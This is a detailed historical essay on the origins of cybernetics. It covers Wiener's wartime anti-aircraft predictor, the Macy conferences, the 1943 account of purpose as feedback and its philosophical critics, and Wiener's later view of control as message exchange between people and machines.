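# Wiener, von Neumann and the cybernetic idea of information exchange between people and machines

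## The people, the dates and the words

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues chose the name in the summer of 1947, taking it from the Greek word for a steersman, and Wiener introduced it publicly in his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. They held that engineers and physiologists had been working on the same problems under different names. A gun that tracks an aircraft, a hand that reaches for a pencil and a body that keeps its temperature all rely on feedback, in which information about the result of an action changes the next action. Later writers have applied the idea to artificial intelligence, and some credit its beginnings to Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann together.

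### The people

Wiener (1894–1964) earned a Harvard doctorate at 18 and taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for most of his life. Von Neumann (1903–1957) was a Hungarian émigré at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, von Neumann turned to computers because his work on the atomic bomb required more calculation than existing machines could do. Arturo Rosenblueth (1900–1970), a Mexican physiologist, was Wiener's closest collaborator. The two had met at a monthly dinner on scientific method at Harvard Medical School. Julian Bigelow (1913–2003) was the engineer on Wiener's main wartime project.

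Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist and neurophysiologist, had wanted since his student days to know how a mind can grasp a number. Walter Pitts (1923–1969), who was about seventeen when they met, had the mathematics that McCulloch lacked. Claude Shannon (1916–2001), of the Bell Telephone Laboratories, worked out how to measure information as the uncertainty that a message removes. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, built the Homeostat, a machine that varied its own settings at random until it recovered its balance. He published *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956.

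### From war work to the books

In the summer of 1940 Wiener sent a memorandum on computing machines to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organised American science for the war. As Wiener recalled in *Cybernetics*, he recommended a machine that would count in digits instead of measuring, use electronic tubes instead of gears, probably work in binary, store its own data, and run from input to result without human intervention. The proposal did not seem urgent enough to act on. Wiener then moved to anti-aircraft fire and, with Bigelow, tried to build a device that would predict an aircraft's path from its earlier positions.

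The ideas from that project reached other fields in May 1942, when Rosenblueth presented them to some twenty scientists, including McCulloch, in New York. The host was the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a charity with a particular interest in medical research. In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", which explains purpose as a kind of feedback. The same year, McCulloch and Pitts published "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity". They treated a nerve cell as a switch that either fires or does not, and showed that networks of such switches can carry out logical operations. Malapi-Nelson writes that psychologists and neurologists largely ignored this second paper, but that computer designers took it up. Von Neumann drew on it in early 1945 for his report on the EDVAC, a planned electronic computer. He borrowed the words "neuron",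 "organ" and "memory" for its parts, but *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that he avoided calling computers brains.

Wiener and von Neumann also called a small meeting of engineers, physiologists and mathematicians at Princeton. Sources disagree about when it took place, but January 1945 is the safer date. Wiener put it in the late winter of 1943–44. McCulloch gave the same date but referred to Wiener's account, so his statement is weak independent evidence. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, dates the meeting to January 1945. Malapi-Nelson also places it in 1945, with the invitations sent in 1944.

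The group thought of itself as a "Teleological Society", from the Greek word for an end or purpose. Asaro counts Rosenblueth and the Harvard computer builder Howard Aiken among its members, though by Wiener's account neither man could come to Princeton. The group did not become a lasting society, and its backers carried on under the name of cybernetics.

One of the few descriptions of the two mathematicians at work together comes from this meeting. In *Recollections of the Many Sources of Cybernetics*, McCulloch says someone asked the physiologists how they would find out what a captured enemy device did if the first one captured had exploded when opened. Wiener proposed feeding it random noise and recording what came out. Von Neumann, whom McCulloch had never seen before, clearly thought this would fail, because a stimulus has to suit what the device can detect. McCulloch remembered the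 argument as a duel between a club and a rapier, after which the two men went to lunch arm in arm. He was writing long afterwards and liked a good story, but he had no obvious reason to invent the disagreement.

Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948, the same year as Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". In 1950 he published *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book for general readers about messages between people and machines. He revised it in 1954. When von Neumann died in 1957, he had not finished a set of lectures comparing the computer with the brain. Wiener died in Stockholm in 1964.

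### The Macy conferences

Between March 1946 and April 1953 the Macy Foundation paid for ten conferences on these subjects. The first five took place about six months apart and the rest annually. Nine met in New York and the last in Princeton. Frank Fremont-Smith ran the series for the foundation and McCulloch chaired the meetings. They meant to keep each meeting to 25 people, including guests, with at least two from every profession, so that any speaker would have at least one listener who knew his jargon.

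*The Macy Conferences*, by the American Society for Cybernetics, lists 21 core members at the opening meeting. Wiener, von Neumann, Pitts and the statistician Leonard Savage were the mathematicians. The group also included physiologists, psychologists, psychiatrists, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, an ecologist, a sociologist and one philosopher. Von Neumann opened with a talk on the state of digital computers, paired with one by the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó on the nervous system. Wiener then spoke on machines that regulate themselves, and Rosenblueth on purposive behaviour. Wiener and von Neumann both claimed that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist ever attended.

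McCulloch called the first five meetings intolerable and remembered people leaving in tears, never to return. No proceedings of those five exist, and the first published record is from the sixth, in 1949. At that meeting the physicist Heinz von Foerster, who found the official title far too long, proposed replacing it with "cybernetics", and the word headed the programme from 1950.

By then the two most famous members, Wiener and von Neumann, were withdrawing. Von Neumann missed the 1949 meeting, and neither man came to any of the last three. The organisers moved the final conference to Princeton for von Neumann's convenience, but he did not attend. Shannon came to three meetings as a guest and Ashby to one. The American Society for Cybernetics concludes that later accounts have overstated the roles of Wiener and especially von Neumann. It compiled its chronicle from historians' books, but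 the attendance lists support its conclusion for the later years.

### What the members agreed on

For the tenth meeting, McCulloch summarized the points on which he thought most members agreed. He warned that readers would find more consensus in his summary than in the published transcripts, because as chairman he had deliberately given the floor to whoever disagreed. The summary is therefore his own view of what the group agreed on, and it is also the best guide to what the group meant by its terms.

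The members defined feedback as an alteration of a system's input by its output. A household thermostat is the usual example. It measures the room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen, and switches the heating on if the room is too cold. It keeps measuring as the heating warms the room, and switches the heating off once the room is warm enough. This repeated cycle of sensing, comparing and acting is a control loop. The feedback is negative because the thermostat responds to the gap between the actual and the chosen temperature by reducing it.

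Negative feedback can still go wrong. Take a unit that can both heat and cool, and suppose that at each step it corrects the room by some multiple *k* of the gap it has just measured. The gap that remains is then (1 − *k*) times the old one:

- With *k* = 0.5, a room that starts 4 degrees too cold is 2 degrees too cold after one step and 1 degree after two.
- With *k* = 1.5 it swings to 2 degrees too warm, then 1 degree too cold, and settles.
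- With *k* = 2.5 it goes from 4 degrees too cold to 6 too warm and then 9 too cold, and each swing is larger than the last.

Engineers call this kind of swinging "hunting". Wiener described it in the steering gear of ships, where a correction that is too strong or too late makes the rudder overshoot one way and then further the other way. McCulloch called feedback that enlarges a deviation "regenerative", though it is commonly called positive feedback. He pointed out that because signals take time to travel, the same circuit may damp slow disturbances and amplify fast ones.

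A servomechanism is a machine that steers itself towards a goal by negative feedback, as a torpedo does when it homes in on a ship's noise. McCulloch added that signals from another source set the state the machine seeks. A thermostat fits this description when a clock lowers its target every night. So does a ship's steering engine, which moves the tiller until its angle matches the one the helmsman has set with the wheel, regardless of the force of the sea.

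The members came to think that energy was the wrong thing to study in all such devices. The current that runs from a thermostat to a boiler is tiny compared with the heat it releases, but it matters because it carries information about the room. McCulloch credited Bigelow with this point. He dated the birth of cybernetics from the moment Bigelow saw that the means of carrying the information did not matter, as long as the machine or animal received information about the outcome of its last act.

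They also agreed on how to distinguish analogue from digital computers. In an analogue computer, a continuous quantity such as a voltage or a length is proportional to a number. In an old thermostat, for example, a metal strip bends further as the room gets warmer. A digital computer has parts that rest in one of a few stable states, and the pattern of those states represents the number. A digital thermostat might hold 20 degrees as the binary figure 10100. The metal strip is only as accurate as its manufacture, but its errors tend to be small. In the digital device, a fault can change any digit, so 20 becomes 21 if the last digit flips and 4 if the first one does. However, a designer can make a digital machine more precise by adding another digit, which costs the same as the one before.

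### What they left open

The group disagreed about whether the brain itself is digital. McCulloch wrote that the group considered on-or-off action the only way in which nerve cells could normally handle so much information. But the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard argued at the first conference, and again at the seventh, that the brain works far more like an analogue device. The quarrel at the seventh left many participants frustrated. McCulloch, who chaired the conferences and had helped develop the switch model of the nerve cell, seems to have recorded his own side's opinion as the general one.

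The members had three candidate mechanisms for memory. One was that use changes the connections between nerves, but McCulloch knew of no evidence that such changes last anywhere in the central nervous system. In 1951 the British physicist Donald MacKay started a dispute over whether information includes meaning, which the group did not resolve. Members used feedback to explain market swings and arms races, but Wiener doubted that his statistical methods would work on social questions because the runs of data were too short. At one conference the members grew so tired of hearing "feedback" applied so widely that they agreed to try to drop the word for the remaining sessions. McCulloch hoped that by the end of the last meeting they would also agree to use "quantity of information" very sparingly. He wrote that their most notable agreement was that they had "learned to know one another a bit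 better".

### The question of credit

None of these people set out to give a theory of artificial intelligence under that name. The term first appears in 1955, in a proposal by the mathematician John McCarthy for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. Most of the work described here was over by then, and von Neumann had less than two years to live. Later readers put together the "cybernetic view of AI" from texts about guns, nerves, computers and messages.

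Crediting Wiener and von Neumann jointly is also problematic. MacTutor's *Norbert Wiener and the Science of Cybernetics* places the birth of cybernetics in 1943, at a meeting of the two men with engineers and neuroscientists, but even Wiener dated the Princeton meeting later than that. Wiener opened his book *Cybernetics* by calling it the outcome of a programme undertaken jointly with Rosenblueth. In a magazine article of the same title, Wiener (1948) named von Neumann among the scientists who joined as the inquiry widened. Asaro thinks Ashby was the first to bring the central concepts together, in a 1940 paper.

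Von Neumann was nevertheless an active participant. He called the Princeton meeting with Wiener, gave the first talk at the first Macy conference, and described his computer in words taken from the nervous system. This shows that the two men shared an interest and, for some years, a vocabulary, but not that they agreed about what a machine is or what a model of the brain has to explain. Crediting them with a single view requires evidence from both Wiener's two books and von Neumann's EDVAC report, work on automata and unfinished lectures.

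## The anti-aircraft predictor and purpose as feedback

The project that brought Wiener and Bigelow together addressed the problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns at moving aircraft. A heavy shell took up to 20 seconds to reach a bomber, and an aircraft flying at 100 metres a second covers two kilometres in that time. Gunners therefore had to aim at the place where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Mechanical devices called predictors already calculated that position, but they generally worked on the assumption that the aircraft would keep flying in a straight line.

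If an aircraft flies perfectly straight and the instruments are perfect, its future position is its present position plus its velocity multiplied by the shell's time of flight. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, explained why this calculation falls short in practice. Tracking instruments have errors, and the crews who work them add more. Air currents and the pilot's handling push even a carefully flown aircraft off its line. An error too small to matter at the aircraft's present position can spoil the forecast, because the predictor multiplies it. If the crew misjudge the speed by 3 metres a second, a forecast 20 seconds ahead is 60 metres out.

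### The prediction filter

Wiener first looked for a circuit whose output would run ahead of its input. No stable circuit can do this exactly, so he tried approximations on the differential analyser, Vannevar Bush's mechanical calculating machine at MIT. The close approximations predicted a straight course well but overshot enormously whenever the target turned. The rougher approximations were steadier but hardly predicted at all. Wiener concluded that he had to trade accuracy against stability, and that he needed a numerical measure to choose the best compromise.

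The number of hits was the obvious measure of a predictor's success, but the mathematics Wiener had in mind could not handle it. He settled on the mean squared error, which is the squared distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the flight. He admitted that this measure had serious faults. Squaring makes a miss of 200 yards count a hundred times as much as a miss of 20 yards. Yet Wiener reckoned that any burst within 40 yards would destroy the aircraft, and that a burst 100 yards away was as useless as one a mile away. His sponsors thought the claim about distant bursts was too strong, citing a calculation for a British gun in which about a fifth of the shells that did vital damage burst more than 400 feet from the target. Wiener kept the measure because he had found nothing closer to the real problem that he could solve.

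He and Bigelow then treated the flight path as a message, meaning a series of measured values spread over time, with the tracking errors as noise on top of it. A filter is a rule or circuit that turns the readings so far into an estimate. Theirs was linear, which means that it multiplies each recent reading by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If *x*(*t*) is the aircraft's deviation from its average path at time *t*, the forecast for *h* seconds ahead is:

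forecast of *x*(*t* + *h*) = *w*₀·*x*(*t*) + *w*₁·*x*(*t* − 1) + *w*₂·*x*(*t* − 2) + …

The weights come from the autocorrelation of the path. This is the average, over the whole record, of each value multiplied by the value *n* seconds later, and *R*(*n*) is its usual symbol. With the best weights, the error that remains has no correlation with any of the readings, since any correlation left over would be something the filter could still use. That condition gives one equation for each past reading *j*:

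*w*₀·*R*(*j*) + *w*₁·*R*(*j* − 1) + *w*₂·*R*(*j* − 2) + … = *R*(*j* + *h*)

Suppose that the deviations have a variance of 1, the readings contain no noise, and the correlation between positions shrinks by a factor of 0.9 for each second between them, so that *R*(*n*) = 0.9ⁿ. For a forecast two seconds ahead, a first weight of 0.81 with all the others at zero satisfies every equation, because 0.81 × 0.9ʲ = 0.9ʲ⁺². The best forecast is therefore 0.81 times the present deviation. If the aircraft is now 100 metres to the left of its average path, its forecast position in two seconds' time is 81 metres to the left. The forecast accounts for 0.81², or about 66%, of the variance, leaving about 34% unpredicted. At 20 seconds the factor falls to 0.12, and more than 98% of the variance is unpredicted.

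In this case the older readings add nothing, but they become useful when the readings are noisy. If each reading has an independent error with a variance of 0.25, a filter that uses only the latest reading works best with a weight of 0.65 and leaves about 48% of the variance unpredicted. Using the previous reading as well, with weights of 0.47 on the latest and 0.24 on the previous one, reduces this to 44%, because the errors in the two readings partly cancel.

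The method works only if the statistics of one stretch of flight resemble those of the next, which Wiener considered a factual question to be settled case by case. He acknowledged that the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had worked out an essentially similar method somewhat earlier. Treating a path as a message with noise brought Wiener close to the measure of information that he and Shannon each published in 1948.

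### The light-spot apparatus

Wiener and Bigelow needed tracks like an aircraft's to test the method, so Bigelow built a machine to produce them in the laboratory. Clockwork moved a guide light across the wall of a room, and an operator tried to follow it with a second light. Bigelow deliberately made the task too hard. The operator's control set the speed of the second light instead of its position, and another mechanism falsified how the control felt in his hand. Wiener reasoned that a person working beyond his ability makes errors with steady statistical properties.

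The apparatus turned the gap between the two lights into a varying voltage and sent it to two recorders. One drew the voltage unaltered, and the other drew it after it had passed through an adjustable circuit, which Wiener and Bigelow had set according to the autocorrelation of earlier runs. Bigelow also found a way to build such circuits from only amplifiers, capacitors and resistors, avoiding coils, which were the least satisfactory parts of ordinary circuits.

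Wiener said that the second recorder predicted the first to a very significant degree, and that the laboratory trials went well enough for him and Bigelow to draw up a detailed plan for a real predictor in the summer of 1942. The Los Angeles Review of Books, however, describes him as trying and failing that year to model a pilot's evasive manoeuvres with these lights. Before anyone built the predictor, the project's sponsors, the fire-control section of the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), asked Wiener and Bigelow to find out how real aircraft fly.

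### Two practice flights

The two men toured proving grounds, arsenals and laboratories, and came back with records of flights 303 and 304, which the Army's Anti-Aircraft Board had tracked at Camp Davis in North Carolina. Wiener calculated his filter's weights from positions at one-second intervals in flight 303. The filter used ten seconds of past readings to predict the position 20 seconds ahead.

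For comparison he used a much simpler method called the memory point, which extends a straight line from a remembered past position through the present one. If the remembered position is ten seconds old, the forecast for 20 seconds ahead is three times the present position minus twice the remembered one. An aircraft that was at 900 yards ten seconds ago and is at 1,000 yards now should be at 1,200 yards in 20 seconds.

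On flight 303, the statistical filter came closer to the true position than the memory-point method at 90 of 134 points. But when Wiener counted every forecast within 40 yards as a hit, the filter scored 43 hits and the memory-point method 41. The filter's weights came from this flight, and Wiener held that a method must also work on other flights. On flight 304, with the same weights, the filter scored 48 hits and the memory-point method 53.

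Wiener tried again and reported to Warren Weaver, who ran the fire-control section, in a letter of January 1943. This time he compared three methods. The first, proposed by Hendrik Bode of the Bell Telephone Laboratories, used a memory point fixed at the start of the flight. The second used a memory point that stayed ten seconds behind the aircraft. The third was Bode's method with a statistical correction for sideways error, based on data from both flights.

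| Method | Hits, flight 303 | Hits, flight 304 |
|---|---|---|
| *December 1942* | | |
| Statistical filter | 43 | 48 |
| Memory point ten seconds back | 41 | 53 |
| *January 1943* | | |
| Memory point fixed at the start | 6 | 35 |
| Memory point ten seconds back | 22 | 55 |
| Fixed memory point, statistically corrected | 23 | 49 |

The counts for flight 303 are much lower in January, and Wiener did not explain why, so the methods can be safely compared only within each report. In both reports, statistics greatly improved the worst method, but the ten-second memory point scored more hits than any other method over the two flights together (94 against 91 in December, and 77 against 72 in January). Wiener could easily improve the results slightly for either flight alone, but not for both at once. He thought a proper design would need tens and probably hundreds of flights.

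Wiener advised against new apparatus mainly because an aircraft has a considerable chance of changing its flight pattern within 20 seconds, and no analysis of earlier readings can reveal a change that has not yet begun. He expected his method to show its advantage at shorter ranges, but there it would compete with light, rapid-firing guns whose crews could correct their aim by watching their own tracer bullets. He also found that the predictors already in service came closer to the best possible results than he had expected. He recommended that the armed services study the question over the long term and for the present concentrate on devices that were quick to make and simple to use. The sponsors agreed that the method had no practical importance for the gunners, though they expected the general theory to find other uses.

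### Pilot and gunner in one system

The predictor's data mixed the behaviour of several people. A record of flight 303 contained the pilot's steering, the bumps in the air, and the errors of the crew on the ground tracking the aircraft through instruments. Wiener separated these by frequency, treating the pilot and the crew each as a band of frequencies in a signal. He found a marked gap at a period of about 13.5 seconds, and assigned the slower movements to the aircraft and the faster ones to the tracking crew, whose errors tended to peak at a period of about ten seconds.

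In the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), the historian Peter Galison describes the same step from the gunner's side. If an aircraft rocks from side to side every two seconds, the person predicting its path does not care whether the cause is the design, the pilot or the wind. A gunner takes time to decide, his hand takes time to move the control, and the gun takes time to turn. All these delays fall between the order to fire and the arrival of the shell, so the analyst has to include them whether they occur in the gunner or the gun. In Galison's reading, Wiener came to see both pilot and gunner as servomechanisms within a single system.

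A prediction filter does not use feedback, since it forecasts only from the readings and receives no information about the result of the shot. The feedback came from the pilot, who corrects his course when he drifts off it, and the tracker, who moves his sight when the target slips away from the centre. In his last letter, Wiener suggested adding feedback to the predictor by comparing Bode's forecasts with the positions the aircraft actually reached, and correcting the next forecast by the error just observed. He called this a negative feedback, and the statistical correction in the table was his refinement of it.

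### The enemy or the engineers

In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, Galison (1994) traced the cybernetic picture of human beings to the predictor. He distinguished Wiener's enemy, a cold and calculating opponent whose moves a machine might anticipate, from the enemy of racist propaganda and the anonymous enemy far below a bomber. Because the gunner could not see or question this opponent, Wiener treated the opponent as a black box, a wartime engineers' term for a unit people use without knowing what is inside. On Galison's account, Wiener next applied the same description to the Allied gunner, and after the war to everyone. To show how far this went, Galison cited a list of 14 mental abilities that the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring gave Wiener to reduce, one by one, to inputs, outputs and circuits.

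The predictor shaped Wiener's thinking, but his reports fit the thesis less well in two respects. Galison says the machine started each time with no data and learned the habits of one particular pilot. This resembles the laboratory trials more than the final tests, in which Wiener carried the weights from one flight over to another. The tests also involved no enemy pilots, as both flight records came from an American base. The project was mainly about aircraft on a roughly straight and level course, and by the end Wiener was forecasting the small deviations of pilots who were trying to fly straight. He told Weaver that deliberate evasion at 10,000 feet or more was too sharply curved for any prediction to be worth attempting, although The New York Review of Books describes the predictor's task as estimating statistically how a pilot will dodge while the shell is in the air.

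In *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Mindell (1996) looks for the origins in engineering before 1940. He follows four groups, each with its own ideas about feedback and the human operator: naval gunnery, the Sperry Gyroscope Company, the Bell Telephone Laboratories and the electrical engineers at MIT. Sperry built autopilots and gun controls, and well before the war its engineers regarded operators as "human servomechanisms" that a system had to regulate. At Bell, Bode and his colleagues had developed a theory of negative feedback for telephone amplifiers. Wiener worked on two of the eighty control projects that the NDRC funded, and he rarely cited any work on feedback between James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors and the end of the war. Mindell adds that secrecy distorted the credit, because the government did not release the NDRC's records until the 1970s, while Wiener renounced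 secret work and wrote for the public.

Mindell takes his title from George Philbrick, a member of the fire-control section, who wrote in 1945 that people "track" during every conscious moment and use each error to get rid of it. Philbrick was describing ordinary life, not combat with an enemy. But he was on the distribution list for Wiener's report, so his remark can't be treated as independent of Wiener's work. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had examined a very similar account of purpose in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among the examples.

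Other historians give more weight to civilian science. In *The Cybernetic Apparatus*, Geoghegan (2012) places cybernetics within a longer effort, supported by the Rockefeller Foundation from the 1910s, to reform the human sciences with new instruments. He traces cybernetics into linguistics and anthropology, where its appeal was scientific neutrality. Galison concedes part of this. He notes that Gregory Bateson used feedback to understand societies, not for military ends, and he does not claim that cybernetics could have arisen only as it did.

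The older record is strong evidence that the picture of a person as a servomechanism did not begin with the enemy pilot. Galison's thesis is stronger as an account of how Wiener came to that picture and why it spread. Galison observes that the war left behind thousands of engineers and scientists who had worked with black boxes and feedback and understood at once what Wiener meant. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering identifies the new step as the decision to generalise a familiar engineering idea as far as it would go. Wiener and his colleagues published that generalisation in January 1943, the month he wrote his last letter on the predictor.

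### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to describe machines and animals in the same terms by leaving out what is inside them. They examined only an object's output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and how that output relates to the input. They defined behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. Because this definition covers almost everything, they narrowed it by a series of divisions.

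"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone or a soaring bird.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes active behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, and as purposeless or random otherwise. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. The paper rejects the view that every machine has a purpose in this sense. A roulette wheel is built to have none. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its movement does not tend towards any particular final state. A gun can be fired at random. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a purpose built into the way it works.

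Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, and defended the concept by pointing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink a glass of water chooses that goal, and the movements follow without his choosing which muscles to contract or in what order. The three men thought physiologists had learned so little about voluntary movement by stimulating the brain's motor areas because the electrode triggered an output but not a purpose.

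"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" next divides purposeful behaviour by whether it uses feedback. In some cases, signals from the goal keep correcting the movement, as they do in the torpedo, and the paper calls this behaviour "teleological". In other cases, no correction is possible once the movement has begun. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that nerve impulses from the eye could hardly reach the muscles in time to change anything. The paper is not quite consistent here, because it also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The snake does need to see the frog to aim before it strikes, but no feedback reduces an error during the strike.

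Feedback behaviour may or may not involve prediction. An amoeba follows a source as it finds it. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this first-order prediction, because the cat has to foresee one path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower also has to foresee the stone's path, and the same is true of anti-aircraft fire. The paper suggests that the senses limit prediction. A bloodhound cannot predict from a scent trail, for example, because smell indicates distance but not movement over time. The paper also speculates that human beings might differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage.

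The paper claims that this analysis applies equally to machines and organisms, but it does not claim that they are alike inside. A machine could match an animal's behaviour and be built quite differently. For example, a television set builds its picture with a single detector that scans about 20 million times a second, while a human eye uses some 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods at once.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also argues for making teleology respectable again. Scientists had dropped it because it seemed to require a cause that comes after its effect, as if the future meal pulled the cat forward. In a feedback account, the cat responds at each moment to the present gap between itself and the mouse, so no cause comes after its effect and the process can be fully deterministic.

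### Delay and the shaking hand

The paper's most specific suggestion is that the main function of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement. A patient with damage to the cerebellum shows no obvious symptoms at rest. But when he is asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this looked exactly like a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, receives an even stronger signal from the other side and overshoots further.

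A correction can be too strong, as in the earlier example of the heating unit. It can also be too late. Suppose that at each step a device corrects its error by a multiple *k* of the error it had one step earlier, because the news takes that long to arrive:

error(*t* + 1) = error(*t*) − *k* × error(*t* − 1)

Start with an error of 10 at two successive steps. The last column shows the stronger correction acting without any delay.

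| Step | *k* = 0.5, delayed | *k* = 1.2, delayed | *k* = 1.2, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | −14 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −2.5 | −11.6 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 5.2 | 0.02 |
| 5 | −1.25 | 19.1 | 0 |

With *k* = 0.5 the error passes through zero, swings a little to the other side and dies away. With *k* = 1.2 the device is still responding to an error that it has already corrected, so at step 2 it pushes an error of −2 down to −14. The swings then grow without limit. Without the delay, the same *k* brings the error almost to zero in three steps. This loop settles for any *k* between 0 and 2 without a delay, but only for *k* between 0 and 1 with a delay of one step, so a slower device has to correct more gently. Wiener later used delay in an argument about machines that act too fast for their operators to correct them.

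The resemblance between the patient and the machine suggested where to look, but it was not yet evidence about the cerebellum. The paper reports no measurements of the patient's delays or of how strongly he corrected his movements. Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* that he and Rosenblueth had seen the paper as setting out a programme for a large body of experiments.

### Taylor's objection and the reply

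Seven years later Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, attacked the definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950). He noted that if behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, an object that stands still while others move around it is behaving. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defined "correlation". He took the word in its ordinary sense, in which two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, as almost any two things do.

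Najafi and Galison retell Taylor's counterexamples: a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by, and a roulette wheel with a lead weight fixed to its rim. In each case, the process ends in a definite relation to some other object or event, so it could count as purposeful. Taylor concluded that the definition excludes nothing and that what it describes has little in common with what people mean by a purpose.

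In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that Richard Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their 1943 paper. They accepted that the weighted roulette wheel was purposeful, but distinguished it from a guided missile because the wheel is passive and the missile active. This changed their scheme, because in 1943 they had treated purposeful behaviour as a kind of active behaviour, so a passive wheel could not have had a purpose.

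Their main reply was a thought experiment, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. A car follows a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were driving instead of a human being. In either case, if the man swerves, the car swerves after him. They held that human beings, as objects of scientific study, do not differ from machines.

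In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's comments, the reply to them and his rejoinder. In the rejoinder, Taylor gave his own account of purpose, which tied it to desire and belief, and he used both words broadly. In his account, a man whose chair collapses under him had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

Taylor's examples seriously undermine the broad class of purposeful behaviour, which depends entirely on an observer's interpretation. They are much weaker against the narrower class of behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The torpedo turns to follow the ship, but the brick does not follow the passer-by if he steps aside. One can test for this kind of purpose by disturbing the object and watching whether it corrects itself. Whether this is all that people mean by purpose remains open. The car example does not settle the question,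 because it stipulates that the purpose is to run the man down. A driver who wanted to return the man's wallet would follow the same path until the last few metres.

The same uncertainty affects the torpedo. If it homes in on noise and a decoy lures it away, its designers will say that it missed. An observer who studies only inputs and outputs could equally say that its goal was the noise and that it succeeded. Some purposes also have no object to send signals. Someone who searches the house for a key that fell down a drain yesterday is acting on purpose, but no feedback from the key can guide him. Saying that a representation of the key guides him would bring back the internal structure that the 1943 method left out.

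A related difficulty is where the goal comes from. *The Things We Do* uses a car's cruise control as an example. The driver chooses the goal by pressing a button at 65 miles an hour, and the device then maintains that speed on hills without his help. The 1943 paper explains how a device corrects its errors but has no separate account of how the goal is chosen.

In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, the American control theorist William Powers (1978) thought the idea had still not received a fair trial in psychology. He complained that psychologists had dismissed it as a mere analogy with machines and had failed to describe control from the point of view of the behaving system. Cruise control shows why that matters. If its sensor reads five miles an hour too low, the car travels at 70 while the device registers 65 and detects no error. An observer at the roadside would think the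 goal was 70, but the device is keeping its own reading at 65.

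## Messages between people and machines

The 1943 paper explained purpose in terms of continuing signals from a goal. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) extended this explanation from individual animals and machines to whole societies. His thesis, as stated in the revised edition of 1954, was that society "can only be understood through a study of the messages" that belong to it and the means of sending them, and that messages from people to machines, from machines to people and between machines would play an ever larger part in it.

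### An order and its reply

Wiener's main example is a small hydroelectric station in the American West or northern Canada, too remote for a resident staff. Its automatic equipment prevents some accidents. For example, it will not connect a generator to the network until the generator's frequency, voltage and phase are right. This equipment would be enough if every day were the same, but industrial demand varies, and a passing cloud can make tens of thousands of offices and homes switch on their lights at midday. A person elsewhere, the load dispatcher, therefore sends the station coded orders over a telephone line or the power lines themselves. The station must also send messages back, because the dispatcher cannot give sensible orders without knowing its state, and in particular whether it has carried out his last order or a fault has delayed it.

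In *Cybernetics*, Wiener had already described machines that send signals to each other without a person in between. The range finders and gun pointers of an anti-aircraft system have to pass signals along too fast for a person to relay them.

His reasoning from such cases to the thesis has four steps:

1. A command is a message. It is in the imperative mood, but it travels by the same means as a statement of fact and can get garbled on the way like any other message.
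2. Effective control needs a message in return, because the person who gives an order has to find out whether the receiver understood and obeyed it.
3. The exchange has the same form with a person or a machine at the other end. The sender is aware of an order that went out and a sign of compliance that came back, and it makes little difference to him what handled the signal in between.
4. Communications are the cement that holds society together.

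Wiener concluded from the first three steps that the theory of control is part of the theory of messages. The fourth step applies this conclusion to society.

A few pages later, Wiener explained that a machine needs reports back on its own actions when its surroundings vary. The figures on a music box don't need to send any back to the mechanism that drives them, because nothing outside the box affects what they have to do. A lift does need them, in his example, because it may be delayed. If the door on a landing opened merely because someone had ordered the lift to that floor, the passenger could step into an empty shaft, so the lock has to respond to the lift's actual presence.

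Wiener claimed that people and machines are alike from the sender's position. He qualified this with the words "as far as my consciousness goes", and allowed that living things and machines differ in detail. In a chapter on language, he described one important difference. Speaker and listener in ordinary conversation work together against confusion, but in a law court or a legislative debate, one side deliberately tries to twist or destroy the other's meaning. A human subordinate can also deceive, for instance by falsely reporting that he has carried out an order. The relays in Wiener's power station could send a false report only by accident. Repeating a message guards well against such accidents but does little to stop a person from lying.

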